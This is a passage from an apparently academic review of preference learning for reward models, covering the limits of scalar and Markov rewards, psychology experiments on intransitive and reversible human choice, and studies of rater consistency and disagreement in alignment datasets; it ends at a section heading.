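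Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that some compromises can never get the highest weighted sum. Suppose one answer scores 10 for kindness and 0 for accuracy, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 for both. If the weights add up to 1, one of the lopsided answers always gets at least 5, while the balanced answer gets 4. But scoring each answer by the lower of its two marks also gives a single number, and the balanced answer then scores highest. So the argument counts against combining marks with fixed weights, but not against every way of reducing them to one number.

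They also note that no single number can represent an absolute priority, such as a rule that no gain in style makes up for any loss of safety. This is true when the amounts of style and safety can vary continuously. With a finite list of answers, a developer can give every safer answer a higher score. But those scores fail to preserve the priority when the choice involves gambles, because a large enough gain in style will then outweigh a small enough risk to safety.

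Their practical objection is more convincing. Describing a squirrel as maximising a single reward called "survival" doesn't help anyone build a reward that would make a machine behave like a squirrel. They recommend keeping objectives separate so people can inspect and change the trade-offs.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward, the standard kind, which depends on the current situation and action but not on what happened earlier. In one example, an agent should always move in the same direction, but may choose which. In another, it faces two situations with two possible actions, and should take a different action in each.

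The second example has a close parallel in chatbots. Suppose users ask for jokes about two political parties, X and Y, equally often. A developer is happy for the chatbot to write both jokes or refuse both, but not to write only one. If $r$ is the score for each response, then

$$[r(X_{\text{write}})+r(Y_{\text{write}})]+[r(X_{\text{refuse}})+r(Y_{\text{refuse}})]=[r(X_{\text{write}})+r(Y_{\text{refuse}})]+[r(X_{\text{refuse}})+r(Y_{\text{write}})]$$

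If writing both jokes and refusing both each get the highest possible total, then writing either one and refusing the other must get it as well. A developer can reward writing both jokes, or refusing both, but can't treat both policies as equally acceptable while ruling out unequal treatment. This is true of any reward model that scores each conversation separately, however good its labels are.

Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms for finding a suitable reward for a task in a known environment, or determining that none exists. They tested one algorithm on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small simulated environments. In nearly every setting, some tasks were impossible to express, and the share of such tasks was larger when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends this work to tasks that have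 several objectives, are sensitive to risk, or depend on what could have happened.

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when a Markov reward suffices. They start from preferences over whole histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms guarantee a utility for each history, but computing it may require a complete memory of the past. A Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. The utility of a step $t$ followed by a history $h$ is then

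$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on what follows. Adding the same first step to two histories can shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. Promises break this rule. Without a promise, staying at home may be better than visiting a friend, but after promising to visit, going is better.

The theorem settles much of the dispute by showing that the reward hypothesis holds for goals that satisfy the five axioms and fails for others. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must leave out goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates the theorem and suggests exploring other assumptions about how rewards relate to preferences.

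The fifth axiom matters less for a typical chatbot than for a robot that receives a reward at every step. A reward model scores the whole prompt and answer together, so its score can reflect a promise made earlier in the conversation. The score still can't represent the joke policy, because that depends on two conversations at once. A single utility for whole answers also still requires the first four axioms, including completeness.

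### Whether comparisons can reveal the scale

Even if a person's preferences satisfy every axiom, preference labels may not contain enough information to recover their utility. Suppose two raters both prefer A to B and B to C, so they give the same labels. The first would give up a guaranteed B only for a gamble with more than a 90% chance of A, and C otherwise. The second would accept the gamble if the chance of A were above 20%. On a scale from 0 for C to 1 for A, B has a utility of 0.9 for the first rater and 0.2 for the second.

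The first rater prefers a chatbot that always gives B to one that gives A half the time and C the other half. The second rater has the opposite preference. But if they always choose the answer they prefer, their labels on A, B and C are identical. A developer could tell the two raters apart by asking about gambles between answers.

Learning from choices also requires an assumption about why people make them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone can't distinguish a person who pursues their preferences from one who systematically acts against them, even if the observer favours simpler explanations. It is reasonable to assume that raters try to pick the better answer, but that assumption doesn't come from the labels.

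### Preferences as evidence of values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to keep preference labels. People form preferences partly from their values, so preferences carry information about those values without being identical to them. Similarly, a doctor can use a patient's temperature as evidence of an infection without assuming that cooling the patient will cure it.

If labels are evidence, a developer can weigh them against other evidence. A choice a rater made after checking the facts can count for more than one made in a few seconds, and a rater's stated reasons can help explain a choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models of human decision-making that allow for limited time and attention, and so give more weight to choices made after longer thought.

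This defence is convincing for many everyday comparisons, where raters can see what is wrong with the worse answer. It is weaker as a defence of a single score. If two answers are incommensurable, labels cannot reveal the correct gap between them because there isn't one. More labels also help only with errors that differ from one rater to another. If most raters mistake a confident tone for accuracy, more labels from similar raters will make the reward model reproduce that mistake more precisely.

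## Laboratory experiments on the consistency of human choice

Preference labels are useful as evidence of people's values only if people choose with some consistency. Psychologists have studied this consistency since the 1950s, mostly with gambles, consumer products and survey questions rather than pieces of writing.

### Choices that go round in a circle

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) reports the classic experiments on intransitive choice. Tversky started from a rule of thumb that seems sensible. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise, so when two applicants' IQ scores differ by no more than 3 points, he picks the more experienced one. Suppose A has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, B has 122 and four years, and C has 124 and two years. The employer prefers A to B and B to C because of their experience, but prefers C to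 A because of the 4-point gap in IQ.

Tversky designed five gambles to tempt people into using this rule:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble's card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in the chance were hard to judge. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and Tversky kept the eight who mostly chose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles but chose e over a, the gambles at opposite ends of the range. These eight then chose between every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions, knowing that they would play some of their chosen gambles for money.

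For six of the eight participants, the majority choices formed a cycle, and Tversky judged the result statistically significant for five. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time.

In a second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose which of two hypothetical applicants to admit to college, using percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky told them that ability mattered most but that the ranks might not be fully reliable. He kept 15 students who seemed to ignore small differences in ability and gave them new profiles, spaced to match the differences they tended to ignore. About 31% of the sets of three applicants produced a cycle, compared with the 20% he would expect from people who have transitive preferences but sometimes waver. None of the students had noticed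 that their choices were intransitive, and a few emphatically denied that this was possible.

Because Tversky screened his participants, these results can't show how common cycles are. He was testing only whether he could produce them reliably. The spacing of the options also affected the results. He gave three versions of the gambles to another 36 students. With the original set, 13 met his screening criterion, compared with 6 when he widened the differences in the chance of winning and 8 when he narrowed the differences in the prize.

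### Transitive preferences that vary between occasions

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober offered a different explanation. They describe an academic adviser who always picks the nearer of two meeting places. On Mondays she teaches next to A, and her ranking is A, B, C. On Wednesdays it is B, C, A, and on Fridays it is C, A, B. Over a term she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, although her preferences are transitive every day. This is Condorcet's example with days in place of voters.

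Transitive preferences that vary in this way still have to satisfy a condition called the triangle inequality:

$$p_{AB}+p_{BC}-p_{AC}\le 1$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the share of occasions on which the person chooses A over B. If someone prefers A to B on 90% of occasions and B to C on 90%, both must be true on at least 80% of occasions, and on all of those a transitive person also prefers A to C. Someone who chose A over C only 70% of the time would break the condition, even though their majority choices contain no cycle. With five options or fewer, a mixture of transitive rankings can explain the choices exactly if every set of three options meets the condition.

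Six of Tversky's eight participants violated the condition, but only one participant's violation was clearly too large to attribute to chance. Regenwetter and colleagues also tested 107 sets of choices pooled across participants in earlier studies and found significant violations in four, about as many as chance would produce.

They then repeated the gamble experiment without screening anyone. Eighteen University of Illinois undergraduates chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times. The pairs came from three sets: Tversky's gambles with prizes adjusted for inflation, gambles with equal expected values, and gambles with prizes such as film rentals. Of the 54 sets of choices, one for each student and set of gambles, two showed statistically significant violations of the condition, and both came from the same person.

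More recent work suggests that a minority of people may have intransitive preferences after all. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Tversky's gamble data and four replications, using models in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time. In the three replications that did not screen participants, a model that breaks the triangle inequality fitted best for 11 of 77 people by one statistical method and had strong support for 20 by another. None of the 11 and one of the 20 were Illinois students.

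Most of the people who appeared intransitive seemed to weigh differences in prize against differences in probability, instead of ignoring small differences as Tversky's rule requires. Birnbaum (2010) had already found that few people's choices fit any rule of that type.

### Why the two explanations are hard to separate

The participant who usually chose e over a shows why the dispute has lasted. For gambles a, c and e, that person's choices give 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, over the limit of 1. Regenwetter and colleagues found that, with only 20 choices per pair, someone with varying transitive preferences could easily exceed the limit by this much. In a Bayesian comparison, Ranyard and colleagues found the same person's choices about ten times as likely under a model that doesn't require transitivity.

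More choices would help here, but not in every case. The adviser's choices meet the condition exactly. Someone who always preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, but picked the option they liked less one time in three, would produce the same percentages however long the experiment ran. Asking people to rank all three options wouldn't settle the question, because a ranking can't contain a cycle. A researcher would have to see someone choose from all three pairs in one frame of mind, but people who remember their first two choices may make the third consistent with them.

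Under either explanation, a single fixed score represents these choices poorly. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the choices of the participant who preferred e to a would predict win rates between 44% and 56% for every pair, as if the participant had almost no preferences, although the actual rates run from 15% to 85%.

The explanations call for different responses from a developer. If a person's preferences are transitive but vary between occasions, the occasion is a kind of hidden context. A reward model given the right information, such as where the adviser is teaching, could learn a suitable score for each occasion. If the preferences are circular at a single moment, no such information will help, and the developer needs a model that predicts each choice from the two answers together.

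### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

People can also give opposite answers when a researcher asks about the same options in two ways. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered participants pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants first chose a bet from each pair and later put a price on each bet separately.

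Many people chose the safer bet and then gave the riskier one a higher price. Reversals in the other direction were much less common:

| Participants | Price requested | Bets played for money | Reversals after choosing the safer bet | Reversals after choosing the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Lowest selling price | No | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Highest buying price | No | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Lowest selling price | Yes | 56% | 11% |

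These reversals were more common in one direction than the other, which random slips would not explain. Participants in the first experiment also reported preferences just as strong when they reversed as when they didn't, so the reversals were not a sign of indifference. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that a person setting a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. A person choosing between bets has no such starting point, so the chances of winning matter more. Lichtenstein and Slovic found reversals again among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

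In 1979 the economists Grether and Plott, in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, tried to explain away preference reversals, for example as a result of weak incentives. The reversals persisted, and were if anything more common when participants' decisions affected their pay. In 1996 James Cox and Grether reduced the number of reversals by having participants price bets repeatedly in a market and see the results (Collins and James, 2015).

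The 1971 experiments used prices, not ratings, so they don't establish that raters would rank chatbot answers differently if they scored each answer out of five instead of comparing two. In earlier work, Lichtenstein and Slovic had found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depended mainly on the chances of winning. The effect seems to require a response on the same scale as one of the attributes, such as a price in dollars for a prize in dollars. Asking raters how many minutes an answer saved them would be a closer parallel, and might lead them to give too much weight to the answer's length.

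### Wording and added options

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the first. Another 155 students read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. The first would leave 400 people dead, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the first. Many Labs, a large replication project, repeated the experiment with 36 groups of participants in 2014 and found the same effect at about half the original size.

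A single score can represent this pattern because the two descriptions are different texts, so one can score higher than the other. But the score would then measure people's reactions to the wording as well as their opinion of the outcome. That may be acceptable when a chatbot is comforting someone, but it is a problem when a patient is deciding on surgery and training with a reward model has led the chatbot to describe the risks in whichever way raters liked best.

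Adding an option can also change people's choices. Suppose restaurant A has better food and restaurant B is closer. A third restaurant should attract no one if it is slightly farther away than A and its food is slightly worse than A's but still better than B's. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that adding a decoy like this increased the share of people who chose the option it resembled, which is known as the attraction effect. No fixed set of scores allows this, because with fixed scores an extra option could never increase A's share.

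Attempts to replicate the decoy effect have had mixed results. In 2014, Shane Frederick and colleagues found the effect when they described products with numbers in a table, but it usually disappeared when people saw pictures or tried the products. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn found it in only a small minority of 91 attempts. Huber and his colleagues replied that many of these experiments didn't meet the conditions the effect needs, such as participants noticing that the decoy is worse. A rater who compares only two answers sees no decoy. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT ranked four to nine answers at once and may have seen several, but prose answers are more like the products people saw in pictures or tried, for which the effect was weak.

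A decoy changes a person's own choice between the original two options. Extra answers can also change which answer has the highest Borda count, but without changing any rater's preferences.

### Whether people make up preferences when asked

Paul Slovic and others took findings like these as evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for one, rather than recalling one they already have. On this view, they build it from whatever considerations come to mind, which depend on the question and how the options are displayed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this theory to RLHF and argue that developers should check whether labels reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine the labels.

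A constructed preference isn't necessarily arbitrary. A rater who chooses answer A in 75% of contexts may be weighing real considerations that favor different answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such labels can be defensible. They are concerned about labels that vary with features a chatbot shouldn't learn from, such as the order of the answers. The theory is also compatible with preferences that vary but are transitive, since a person could construct a different transitive ranking each time.

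Charles Plott, who had tried to explain preference reversals away, later proposed that people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them. The drop in reversals after repeated market trading fits his view. Even if he is right, this gives little reason to trust preference labels, because raters usually see each prompt once and never find out whether the answer they chose would have served them better.

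### Survey answers from people without opinions

Some people may have no preference on a question they are asked. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse examined interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed sides, and on some issues their earlier answers predicted their later ones poorly. On whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the answers four years apart would have matched less well. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions on this question and the rest answered more or less at random.

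In 1975, Christopher Achen argued that people's answers varied because vague questions made them report even stable opinions imprecisely. Once he corrected for this kind of measurement error, the opinions looked highly stable.

The explanations are hard to separate because they can predict identical answers. Suppose opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split. If half of the respondents have fixed opinions and half answer at random, 75% will give the same answer in any two interviews. The same is true if everyone has a fixed opinion and misreports it about 15% of the time. Over three interviews, the two explanations still predict exactly the same mix of answers. Their predictions differ only with a fourth interview, when 56% of respondents would give the same answer every time under the first explanation and 53% under the second.

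The difference between having no opinion and reporting one imprecisely matters when a developer wants to learn a particular rater's preferences. Repeating the question will eventually reveal an opinion that the rater reports imprecisely, but if the rater has no opinion, it will only confirm a 50–50 split. Random answers do limited harm to a reward model trained on many raters. If 80% of the raters with a view prefer A to B and half of all labels are coin tosses, A still wins 65% of comparisons, though the gap between the scores falls from 1.39 to 0.62. Raters without a view can do more damage if they share a habit, such as picking the longer answer.

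### From gambles to written answers

The experiments on intransitivity used options in which every gain on one attribute meant a loss on another, and Tversky spaced the options so that he expected cycles. Many pairs of chatbot answers involve no such trade-off. One answer may be both more accurate and clearer, so a rater who compares them on either attribute will prefer it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences where the difference in quality is clear. They expect preferences to be less stable in judgements about political neutrality, harm or emotional support, which are closer to Converse's questions than to a choice between a correct answer and a wrong one.

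Cycles may also depend on how raters read the answers. Tversky expected cycles when people compare options one attribute at a time. He proved that if options differ in three or more attributes and people add up the separate comparisons, their preferences are sure to be transitive only if each advantage counts in proportion to how large it feels. He thought people were more likely to judge each option as a whole, which guarantees transitivity, when they meet the options one after another, as when political candidates speak in turn. Raters who read two long answers in turn may judge them this way. Asking raters to compare the answers first for accuracy, then for tone and then for length may make cycles more likely.

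When raters are forced to choose, some apparent cycles will come from raters who have no preference, with texts as well as gambles. A rater who compares three equally good answers in pairs and picks at random each time will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting participants say that they are indifferent, an option many rating interfaces could easily add.

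With gambles, a researcher can also calculate expected values and check whether an inconsistent choice lowered the participant's expected payoff. Developers can rarely do this with chatbot answers, so when a rater chooses differently on two occasions, they often can't tell which choice, if either, was the mistake.

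## Repeat judgements by the same rater in alignment datasets

Test–retest agreement measures how often raters give the same judgement, rather than contradict themselves, when shown the same item again. Developers can't calculate it for most preference datasets, because the raters rarely judge the same answer twice.

Ghafouri and colleagues found two datasets in which some raters had judged the same item, or a very similar one, more than once. In PRISM, people talked to chatbots and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer various requests, from 0 to 100. Both datasets contain scores for single items, so they provide only indirect evidence about preference labels.

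### Similar items with different scores

To find similar items, the researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 meaning identical. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody scored the same request twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences within a rater's scores.

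By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Neither figure cleanly measures how often raters contradict themselves.

In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the others, the rater may have liked one answer more. In a robustness check with the same threshold, which covered 43,933 pairs, the inconsistency rate was 54.9%. Ghafouri and colleagues don't reconcile this with the 19.9%. In the larger pool, the rate stayed between 54% and 55% whether they required a similarity of 0.6 or 1. If raters were contradicting themselves about similar items, the rate would probably fall as the items became more alike. Differences between the answers are a more likely explanation. The paper also says the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That is close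 to the rate in the larger pool, so it may have the same explanation.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, each scored by 90 to 100 people. The researchers judged that three pairs asked for the same thing in different words. In each of the other four, they expected one request to score higher, such as a request about winning the trust of children under 12 online compared with one about teenagers. The results were as follows:

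| Difference between a rater's two scores | Equivalent requests | One request more harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points or less | 199 | 255 |
| More than 15 points, in the expected direction | – | 106 |
| More than 15 points, with no difference expected or in the wrong direction | 82 | 31 |

Nearly half of the large differences therefore came from raters who correctly gave the more harmful request the higher score. That leaves 113 of 673 cases (17%) that are hard to justify. In one of the more extreme cases, a rater gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version, though the rater may have misread the scale.

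### Identical answers with different scores

The clearest evidence is 44 cases from PRISM in which one rater gave the same answer, from the same chatbot to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by what they thought had gone wrong:

| Explanation | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater had no preference | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
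| The rater constructed a preference on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| The rater misread the answer or the task | 4 | A reply that repeated the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| The rater had a real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

The researchers inferred these explanations from the text and the scores, without asking the raters. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in the first group, along with seven of the eight factual ones. This pattern largely follows from how they defined the categories, though they treat it as support for them. They put a case in the first group mainly when they couldn't think of a reason to prefer such an answer.

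Because the researchers selected cases with large differences, the table doesn't show how common each problem is among all ratings. They don't report how many identical answers received similar scores. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, the kind of judgement that worries them most.

Scores can also vary in ways that wouldn't affect a preference label. A rater who is harsher on Tuesday than on Monday might take 20 points off every answer and still choose the same answer from each pair. How often scores change therefore doesn't measure how often choices would change.

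### Consistency and strictness about harm

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases judgements in one direction. They used three AI models to sort the PluriHarms requests into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected if the scores had been grouped at random. They treated a higher ratio as greater inconsistency. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average score was −0.65.

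This measure doesn't use repeated requests, and it can penalise careful judgement. Suppose a theme contains five requests about self-harm, two of them from people trying to prevent it. A rater who scores all five at 90 counts as perfectly consistent because the scores don't vary. A rater who scores the two preventive requests at 10 and the other three at 90 has a high variance and a lower average. The link between consistency and strictness may therefore exist partly because lenient raters draw more distinctions within a theme.

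The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half of raters, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 requests. The researchers don't give the total number of requests, but 17 is 18.6% of about 91. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11 verdicts. One half was stricter than the other, so some verdicts would probably have changed even if every rater had firm views. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would help show how much of the effect is due to strictness or chance.

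The study did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, so it doesn't show whether filtering would improve one. Choosing different kinds of people as raters probably wouldn't help much, because age, politics, religion and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio. The ratio varied more than four times as much between themes as between raters.

### Pairwise choices repeated after three days

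*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a small but direct test of preference labels. Its participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Both answers came from the same language model, but only one drew on personal information about the participant. The options were "much better" or "slightly better" for either answer, or "about the same". Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices:

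| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Suppose each rater has a settled preference, and each label matches it with probability $p$. If errors are independent and equally likely each time, the two labels agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.68 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.8$$

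Agreement of 68% corresponds to labels that are right 80% of the time. The same calculation gives 85% for strong preferences and 71% for slight ones.

The calculation assumes that raters always choose one of the two answers, but on the second occasion they could also answer "about the same", which counted as a disagreement. In the full study, 18% of judgements were ties. If the same share of the repeats were ties, reliability among the remaining choices would be about 91%.

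The sample is also small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for agreement would be about 57% to 79%, and comparisons from the same ten people are not fully independent. The difference between strong and slight preferences is plausible, but it could be due to chance.

Participants would also agree with themselves 68% of the time if they had fixed preferences on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. As with Converse's interviews, two rounds of answers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

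Participants may have changed their choices because the paired answers differed mainly in how personal they were, which is largely a matter of taste, or because their needs changed over the three days. Their choices might have been expected to be stable, since they were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences. Raters would probably agree with themselves more often when one answer is plainly wrong.

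Test–retest agreement also helps in judging a reward model's accuracy. If labels are right 80% of the time, even a reward model that correctly predicted every rater's settled preference would match only 80% of the labels. The paper's reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences. That is almost the same as the 73.9% agreement on repeats, but the model's estimated ceiling for strong preferences is higher, at 85%, because errors in either session reduce test–retest agreement.

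### Scoring answers separately and comparing them

Another way to test a preference is to ask for it in a different format. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people score answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also collected direct comparisons of the same answers, in which people could call the two equal. They then worked out which answer in each pair had the higher score and checked whether the comparison gave the same result. Across 500 comparisons, it did so only 40.6% of the time:

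| Result | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both formats rate the answers equal | 13.3% |
| One format favours an answer and the other rates them equal | 45.0% |
| The formats favour opposite answers | 14.2% |

Most of the conflict comes from pairs that were tied in one format but not the other. Ties are common on a seven-point scale because two answers can easily get the same score even if a rater slightly prefers one. When neither format produced a tie, the preferred answer was the same 66% of the time.

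Bansal and colleagues collected the scores and comparisons independently, so some of the conflict may reflect differences between people. To measure agreement within the same format, they checked one person's comparison against the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. The same rule applied to the table gives 63.1% agreement between scores and comparisons. These similar figures suggest that much of the conflict comes from differences between people and that changing the format added little. However, both figures are low, since unrelated scores and comparisons with the same proportions of ties and wins would get about 56% under this rule.

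Raters may attend to different qualities when they compare answers than when they score them separately. In one example, people comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people scoring them separately marked the dense answer down.

Whether people score answers or compare them can also affect which training method looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both provided by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the results with a reference model's answers, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. This reversal is too small to mean much, but the large advantage of training on comparisons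 disappeared.

### Cycles in labels from people and AI models

Repeating a comparison doesn't reveal whether a rater's preferences are transitive, because a judge who always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A gives the same answers every time. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cycles within one set of judgements from changes between sets. A judge who picks a new ranking at random for each set never produces a cycle but is completely unreliable.

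Errors alone can also create cycles. If a rater has a transitive ranking of three answers and each label is independently right with probability $p$, the chance of a cycle is $p(1-p)$. At 80% reliability that is 16%, so cycles in about one in six sets of three answers would not be evidence of circular preferences.

To count cycles in people's labels directly, a developer needs a rater, or a group of raters, to have compared all three pairs from a set of three answers. Many datasets lack these comparisons. If a dataset contains a random tenth of the possible pairs, only one in 1,000 sets of three is complete. Pokharel and colleagues show that the complete sets still give an unbiased estimate of the cycle rate when the pairs are sampled at random, so a developer could get a useful figure without labelling every pair.

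Collecting more preferences doesn't solve the problem. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) compiles 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but reports cycle rates only for AI judges. Nearly all of these preferences come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a later comment with a higher vote total counts as preferred to an earlier one. Labels based on vote totals can't contain a cycle, whatever the individual voters prefer.

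Among the AI judges, GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7% of the sets of three tested, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%. Jahan and colleagues left out sets in which two of the comparisons already ruled out a cycle, so the rates would be lower across all sets.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether random variation around a single ranking could explain such results. They had seven language models repeatedly choose between jokes, people to sacrifice in a car accident, cities by population and isotopes by half-life, varying the wording of the question and the order of the options. In nearly every case, the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than chance would explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than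 an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

A mixture of several transitive rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking, as it would for the academic adviser whose preferences varied with the day of the week. Chawla and colleagues suggest that language models may contain several perspectives learned from many human authors. That may be true of moral dilemmas, but fitting one model's choices about half-lives also took the equivalent of about 4.5 rankings. Half-lives have only one correct order, so the extra rankings must reflect different mistakes rather than different values.

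These results matter to developers who use AI models as raters, but they don't show how often people's preferences form cycles. A language model's choices may combine patterns from many authors, so they may not show whether a single human rater's preferences are consistent.

### When errors average out

Unreliable labels can still produce a reliable reward model. If raters share a preference and each label is independently right 80% of the time, a majority of three labels is right 90% of the time, and a majority of five 94%. Averaging across similar prompts can also help, even with one label per pair. The errors still shrink the gaps between scores, as random answers do.

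Two pairs of requests from PluriHarms show when averaging across raters works. One pair asks how to find weaknesses in an app, in the words of a security researcher or of someone studying the subject. About 22% of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, but these differences almost entirely cancelled out, and the averages were 48 and 49. The other pair asks for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Here 24% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, and the averages were 80 and 65. More raters of the same kind would measure that 15-point gap more precisely but not remove it. The gap may not be an error, since the first version mentions ignoring alarms and could reasonably seem more reckless. But if the two requests are equally dangerous, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, the average is wrong for at least one of them.

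Averaging labels can also reverse the majority's preference when some groups label less reliably than others. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B. If everyone's labels match their own preferences 80% of the time, A wins 56% of comparisons. But if the labels match 60% of the time for A's supporters and 95% for B's, A wins only 38%. Collecting more labels would then make the reward model more confident in the minority's choice.

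A developer could correct for this by using repeated items to estimate each group's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to identify someone who answers at random on a numerical scale, but it gives only a rough estimate of reliability for pairwise choices. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true agreement is 68% could easily score from 48% to 88%. Pooling the repeats from 50 similar raters would reduce the margin to about three percentage points either way.

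Repeats can't detect a bias that affects both judgements in the same way. Raters who always chose the longer answer would agree with themselves every time.

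## Disagreement between raters in alignment datasets

Raters whose own labels are consistent may still disagree with one another. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the raters who labelled the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another at a similar rate in its 2020 work on summarisation. Anthropic reported in 2022 that its researchers agreed with its raters only about 63% of the time.

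These averages don't show where the disagreement lies. Two randomly chosen raters would agree 73% of the time if every pair of answers split raters 84 to 16, or if raters were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs several people's labels for the same pair.

### How often raters split, and over what

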